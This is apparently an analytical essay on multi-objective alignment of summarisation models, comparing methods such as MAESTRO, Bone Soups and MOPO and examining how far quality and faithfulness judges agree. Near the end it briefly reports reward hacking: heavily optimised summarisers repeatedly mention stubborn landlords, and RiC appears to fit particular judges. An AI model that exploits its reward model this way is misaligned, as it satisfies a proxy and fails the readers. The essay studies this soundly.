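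The BART judge most likely scored both summaries in each pair, and the one with the higher score was labelled as better. If so, the same judge set the training labels and scored the final test. The comparison between RACO and its two rivals would still be fair in a narrow sense, since it would show which of the three methods learned best from the judge's labels. It would not show whether the summaries contained fewer invented motives, because the judge learned little about motives.

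An independent reproduction doesn't settle the question because it did not include Reddit summaries. For a 2026 reproducibility challenge, ai-sherpa rebuilt the method from the paper in *RACO reproduction bundle* and ran it on toy problems and on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Chen and colleagues also don't report the percentage of pairs on which quality and faithfulness disagreed. The corresponding figure for conciseness was 60%. They motivate the test with smoother summaries that add unstated inferences, but they don't show that the training pairs contained many such summaries. Quality and faithfulness could disagree on a pair because one summary included an invented motive or because one of the labels was wrong.

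Summary length may also have affected the scores. The models could write up to 512 tokens, compared with 48 in earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues. The GPT-2 judge probably scores longer summaries higher, and the BART judge was trained on one-sentence summaries. Without the average lengths, readers can't tell whether moving along the front changed how the models summarised or just how much they wrote.

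The paper includes no summaries from this test and no human ratings of them. All four of its printed examples come from the safety experiments on BeaverTails. In those experiments, GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's replies with those of the other two methods, and RACO won more than half the time in 18 of 24 comparisons, with win rates from 43% to 79%. This is decent evidence that RACO can be useful for chatbot safety. A similar comparison of the Reddit summaries, with separate questions about quality and faithfulness, would have been much more informative than the judge scores alone.

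### Setting a minimum for faithfulness

A developer could also avoid choosing weights altogether. Most readers want the best summary that is faithful enough, and would not accept a little more invented detail for a little more polish at a fixed rate.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis, develops a method along these lines called MOPO. It maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. A paper on the method, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, gives as its reason that conflicting human objectives have no natural single scale. With quality as the main objective and b as the lowest acceptable average faithfulness, the problem in terms of scores is

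$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_q(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_f(x,y)\big] \ge b$$

If some model can meet the threshold with room to spare, the best one has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_q(x,y) + \lambda\, r_f(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here λ is zero if training for quality alone already meets the threshold, and otherwise just large enough to meet it. The objective is again a weighted sum. For example, a λ of 2 is equivalent to weights of one third on quality and two thirds on faithfulness, with a KL penalty a third as strong. In theory, then, weighting can produce any model that a minimum on average faithfulness can. But with a minimum, the developer doesn't have to guess the weight, and rescaling the faithfulness score doesn't change the result, provided the threshold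 is rescaled too.

Agnihotri tested MOPO on Reddit summaries and chatbot replies using phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and reports that the method isn't very sensitive to its settings. Agnihotri compares MOPO with other methods using Pareto fronts, so the comparisons are of averages over many outputs.

A constraint on average faithfulness doesn't protect someone who reads only one summary. The previous section gave three summaries hypothetical scores for quality and faithfulness: A (0.2, 1.0), B (0.5, 0.6) and C (1.0, 0.1). If average faithfulness must be at least 0.5 and we leave out the KL penalty, the best policy writes A 44% of the time and C 56% of the time, for an average quality of 0.64. Most readers would then get C, the summary with the invented motive.

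Applying the minimum to each summary gives a different result:

$$\max_{y}\; r_q(x,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_f(x,y) \ge b$$

Setting b to 0.5 rules out C, and B beats A on quality. No weighting of the two scores could put B first. Chen and colleagues note that mathematicians have long used this approach, called the ε-constraint method, to reach parts of a Pareto front that weighted sums miss.

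A developer could apply it without new training by generating several summaries of a post, discarding those below the minimum, and keeping the one with the highest quality score. Ladhak and colleagues built a similar selector in 2021. It chose the most reworded summary that passed a faithfulness checker, and on news headlines its summaries were 2.5 points more faithful than their amount of copying would predict. Their checker was trained on human judgements of whole summaries, while the BART judge was trained mainly on swapped names and numbers. If the BART judge gave C a 0.5 because C's deadline matches the post, C would meet the minimum and be kept for its higher quality score.

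## October 2026: how far the two judges disagree

In February, Chen and colleagues trained summarisers on conflicts between quality and faithfulness, but didn't report how common those conflicts were. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that the GPT-2 and BART judges put two summaries in the same order 43.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated scores. This measurement is useful, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the two objectives barely conflict on Reddit posts.

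### One model for every weighting

The paper's main contribution is MAESTRO, a method for training a single Llama-2 7B model that takes the objective weights from its prompt. The prompt begins with a percentage for each objective and then describes the objectives. The description of quality is "state the main point of the post briefly and clearly", and that of faithfulness is "keep the summary true to the original post; add nothing it does not state".

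The rewards come from the GPT-2 and BART judges, so the model learns to write whatever they score highly, whether or not it fits the descriptions.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw weightings at random, and have the model summarise eight posts with them.
2. Score the summaries, and make the weightings that did badly more likely to come up.
3. Draw new weightings for another 64 posts, and train the model on the weighted scores with reinforcement learning.

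The researchers call the changing distribution of weightings an adversary, because it keeps moving towards those that the model serves worst. The aim is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[w_q J_q(w) + w_f J_f(w)\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, and J_q(w) and J_f(w) are the average quality and faithfulness scores of its summaries under weighting w. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to one. The values in α control whether even or lopsided weights come up more often.

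No fixed distribution worked well in all of the researchers' chatbot tests. The one that favoured even weights was the best of three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. They didn't repeat this comparison on Reddit posts, so it isn't clear that the adversary helps there.

MAESTRO also only partly corrects for differences in scale between the objectives. Step 2 compares each score with the others in the batch, so the units hardly matter, but step 3 uses the raw scores, so a 50% weight on each objective still doesn't give them equal influence.

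### Bone Soups and Panacea

The researchers compared MAESTRO with five other methods: MORLHF, Rewarded Soups, RiC, Panacea and Bone Soups. Panacea also trains one model for all weightings, but uses the weights to scale small sets of parameters added to the model. Panacea draws the weightings from a fixed distribution.

Bone Soups is a variation on Rewarded Soups. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each of the two models on a mixture of both scores, such as 70% quality and 30% faithfulness for one and the reverse for the other. They then merge the models' parameters in shares λ₁ and λ₂ that solve

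$$0.7\lambda_1 + 0.3\lambda_2 = w_q, \qquad 0.3\lambda_1 + 0.7\lambda_2 = w_f$$

Equal weights give the two models equal shares. Putting all the weight on quality gives λ₁ = 1.75 and λ₂ = −0.75, so the merged model lies beyond the first model, away from the second.

This reduces the error from parameter averaging when one score falls faster than the other. In a toy example from Xie and colleagues, the best value of one parameter is −0.6. Averaging two pure specialists gives 0, while averaging two models trained on 60–40 mixtures gives −0.58.

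### Two ways to measure a front

Hypervolume is the area between a Pareto front and a reference point worse than everything on it. The researchers take the lowest score that any method got on each criterion, then subtract a tenth of that criterion's range. Suppose four models have quality and faithfulness scores of (80, 60), (70, 75), (65, 70) and (50, 90). The reference point is then (47, 57), and the area is

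$$33\times 3 + 23\times 15 + 3\times 15 = 489$$

The third model adds nothing because the second dominates it. The fourth is by far the most faithful but adds only 45, because its quality is barely above the reference point.

The inner product is the average weighted score over the eleven weightings tested:

$$\text{IP} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{w}\big(w_q J_q(w) + w_f J_f(w)\big)$$

The inner product measures whether a model does well on the objective the user asked for. Unlike the hypervolume ranking, the inner-product ranking depends on the units. Multiplying every faithfulness score by five would multiply all the hypervolumes by five and leave their order unchanged, but it could change which method has the best inner product.

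### A tie on Reddit

The table gives averages and standard deviations over five random seeds, except for MORLHF, for which the paper doesn't report them. The last two columns show the weighted score at each method's worst and best weightings. The best score is the worst score plus the gap reported in the paper.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst weighting | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
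| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 ± 0.014 | −0.27 | 1.68 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 ± 0.024 | −0.18 | 2.07 |
| RiC | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 ± 0.024 | −0.24 | 1.08 |
| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | 0.670 ± 0.015 | −0.62 | 2.52 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 0.604 ± 0.041 | −0.28 | 1.87 |

MAESTRO's hypervolume is 0.008 higher than Bone Soups', but the standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so the two are tied. MAESTRO's results also varied more between seeds. Bone Soups did better on the inner product and at the worst weighting, so on these judges' scores there is a slightly stronger case for calling it the best method for Reddit posts. MAESTRO has a clearer advantage in processor time. On a chatbot task, it took about 9 hours, compared with at least 19 for Bone Soups and 102 for training separately for each weighting.

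Panacea has the highest inner product and the lowest hypervolume. When one score had nearly all the weight, Panacea probably averaged very high on that score and did poorly on the other. Such a result counts fully toward the inner product but adds little to the hypervolume.

The ranking of the methods also varies between papers. In Xie and colleagues' own test on Reddit posts, apparently with the same two judges, RiC had a larger hypervolume than Bone Soups, 1.23 against 1.12. The two papers' hypervolumes are not directly comparable because the reference points differ. Xie and colleagues also limited summaries to 48 tokens, while the October researchers allowed 128. The October researchers left out a final step of Bone Soups that pushes the merged model further from its starting point, because the published code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set.

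### Agreement before training

To measure how much the objectives conflict, the researchers scored summaries from the supervised fine-tuned model, before any training on either score. They counted how often the two Reddit judges ranked a pair of summaries in the same order, and did the same for the chatbot judges. The table also gives the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The Reddit judges ranked 43.6% of pairs in the same order, so their correlation, assuming no ties, is 0.436 − 0.564 = −0.128.

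| Task | Judges | Same order | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 | −0.48 |
| Chatbot (BeaverTails) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 | −0.48 |
| Chatbot (BeaverTails) | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 | −0.29 |
| Chatbot (HH-RLHF) | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 | −0.23 |
| Reddit | GPT-2 quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 | −0.13 |
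| Reddit | DeBERTa quality, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 | −0.12 |

Spearman's correlation compares the rankings that two judges give to the same outputs. The reported value of −0.191 isn't independent support for the agreement figures, because a Kendall correlation of −0.128 implies exactly that value if the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

The judges disagree on 56.4% of pairs, which is a weak disagreement but probably not due to chance. If their scores were unrelated, the Kendall correlation across 2,000 summaries would rarely be more than 0.03 from zero. Whether to call this a conflict is partly a matter of presentation. The researchers say the objectives barely conflict. Chen and colleagues found that rankings by quality and conciseness differed on 60% of their training pairs, and presented this as a conflict that needed a new method.

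### Do the pairs come from the same post?

The paper doesn't specify whether the two summaries in a pair are of the same post, only that the agreement figure is "averaged over the preference grid", meaning the set of weightings. The most natural reading is that the model wrote one summary of each post at each weighting, and the researchers compared summaries of different posts written at the same weighting.

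That would be a serious limitation, because a summariser never has to choose between summaries of different posts. Suppose two summaries of a simple post have quality and faithfulness scores of (3, 5) and (4, 4), and two summaries of a confusing post have (1, 3) and (2, 2). The judges disagree about which summary of each post is better, but in all four comparisons between posts they both prefer the summary of the simple post. They therefore agree on four of the six pairs, or 67%, even though they disagree on both of the choices a summariser would face.

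The bias could also make the judges seem to conflict more than they do. For example, posts that ask for advice might get high quality scores and low faithfulness scores whatever the summary says. Comparing several summaries of each post would avoid both problems.

### Unrelated scores can still produce a trade-off

When two judges' scores are unrelated, raising one does nothing for the other, so if a model can change only so much, improving one score limits how much it can improve the other. This trade-off disappears when the scores agree almost perfectly, because the same summary is then best on both. That contradicts the researchers' explanation that two judges who score summaries almost independently leave "little trade-off to trace".

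The paper's own formula for the best KL-penalised model shows this. That model makes a summary more likely in proportion to exp((w_q r_q + w_f r_f)/β). Suppose that, for a given post, both scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is ρ. Training then raises the average scores by

$$\Delta_q = \frac{w_q + \rho\,w_f}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_f = \frac{w_f + \rho\,w_q}{\beta}$$

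The table shows these gains for quality and faithfulness with β set to 1. In the chatbot row, the gains are for harmlessness and helpfulness instead. The values of ρ for the two real tasks follow from the agreement figures, assuming those figures hold within a single post or question.

| Relation between the scores | All weight on the first | Equal weights | All weight on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
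| Chatbot, ρ = −0.68 | 1.00, −0.68 | 0.16, 0.16 | −0.68, 1.00 |
| Reddit, ρ = −0.20 | 1.00, −0.20 | 0.40, 0.40 | −0.20, 1.00 |
| Unrelated, ρ = 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| Perfect agreement, ρ = 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The two objectives conflict less on Reddit than on the chatbot task, since weighting them equally raises both scores quite a lot. The researchers are right about this, but wrong to expect a very short Pareto front as a result. It should still be about 70% as long as the front for the chatbot task.

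Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that the weights matter. In every pair of the eleven weightings they compared for Bone Soups, Rewarded Soups and MOD, the one with more weight on quality had a higher average quality score and a lower average faithfulness score. Merging two models could produce this pattern even if a better-trained model could score well on both. Bone Soups had almost twice the hypervolume of Rewarded Soups, so much of the apparent trade-off in Rewarded Soups came from the method.

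The correlation could also change during training. The 43.6% figure describes summaries from a supervised model, while reinforcement learning pushes a model towards unusual summaries with very high scores. In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, the reward model's scores matched people's judgements fairly well on ordinary summaries, but strong optimisation against it produced summaries that repeatedly mentioned stubborn landlords. Similarly, a quality score that is almost unrelated to faithfulness at first could conflict sharply with it once a model learns that confident explanations score well. Measuring agreement again on the trained models' summaries would have tested this.

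### The front that collapsed

When the paper's GPT-2 judge was replaced with the DeBERTa judge, MAESTRO's front collapsed to a single point, and its summaries were nearly identical at every weighting. Even MORLHF's front spread out only slightly, although MORLHF trains a separate model for each weighting.

The DeBERTa and BART judges agree on 43.8% of pairs, and the GPT-2 and BART judges agree on 43.6%. This difference of 0.2 percentage points can't explain why only one front collapsed, though the researchers again attribute the collapse to a lack of conflict between the judges.

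Fronts can also collapse when judges disagree strongly. The researchers tested another method, MO-ODPO, on harmlessness and helpfulness, where agreement is only 26%. Its front collapsed too. They attributed this to their training set-up, because the original MO-ODPO paper had reported a wide front with a larger model and longer training. The training set-up could also explain the DeBERTa result.

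One possible cause is the KL penalty, which the researchers say may restrain a single model serving every weighting more than it restrains a model trained for just one. They got better chatbot fronts when they halved the penalty and doubled the amount of drift allowed, but they don't report trying this on Reddit posts. That effect wouldn't explain MORLHF's narrow front, since each of its models serves only one weighting. Differences in scale might explain it, because if the faithfulness scores vary much more than the DeBERTa scores, faithfulness will dominate at most weightings and most of the MORLHF models will end up close together.

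Other work suggests a trade-off between these two judges' scores. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the DeBERTa and BART judges on Reddit summaries from Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Its method, MEAL, uses a small network to choose the weights for each post during training. At one end of its curve, RiC scored higher than MEAL on faithfulness, but its DeBERTa score was "drastically compromised".

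Xu and colleagues also found that raising RiC's weight on an objective sometimes lowered the score for that objective, so poor training may explain part of that loss. Still, MEAL didn't reach the same faithfulness at any weighting, so RiC's result extends the front. Chen and colleagues, using the GPT-2 judge, also found the largest differences between methods at unequal weights, which suggests that the weights affected the summaries.

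### A real conflict or an artefact of the judges?

Even a perfect measurement of these scores wouldn't show how far quality and faithfulness conflict, because both judges make many mistakes. Suppose the quality judge orders a share a of pairs correctly, the faithfulness judge orders a share b correctly, and their errors are random and unrelated. If the true orders agree on a share A of pairs, the judges will agree on a share Â given by

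$$2\hat A - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)(2A-1)$$

The near-copies of the GPT-2 judge were right on about 60% of pairs. If the GPT-2 judge is also right on 60%, and the BART judge on 65%, which is generous given its results on news, the two would agree on 47% of pairs if quality and faithfulness always conflicted and on 53% if they never did. Agreement would therefore be close to 50% however often quality and faithfulness conflict, so a result near 50% can't show that there is no real conflict.

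The measured 43.6% is below that range. The judges may be more accurate on these summaries than assumed, or something other than quality and faithfulness may push their scores in opposite directions. Length is an obvious candidate, because the GPT-2 judge probably scores longer summaries higher and the BART judge may score them lower. Copying is another, since copied sentences are easy to support but make poor summaries. If length or copying is responsible, some of the measured conflict is an artefact, and it could still be masking a real conflict over invented motives.

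Scoring the same Reddit summaries with a different faithfulness judge would show whether MAESTRO, Bone Soups and RiC keep their positions, but nobody has done this. RiC came fairly close to the other two on Reddit. When the researchers used other judges in the chatbot tests, MAESTRO stayed ahead but RiC's front collapsed, which suggests that RiC had learned to satisfy particular judges.

By early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper or a replication of its Reddit results. The most informative follow-up would have one group of people rate the quality of several summaries of each post and another group check each claim against the post. Repeating this with models trained heavily on each objective would show whether the conflict grows. OpenAI's 2020 ratings could give a first estimate without new annotation, because labellers scored several summaries of the same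 post for both accuracy and overall quality. That estimate would probably understate the conflict, since the labellers considered accuracy when judging overall quality.
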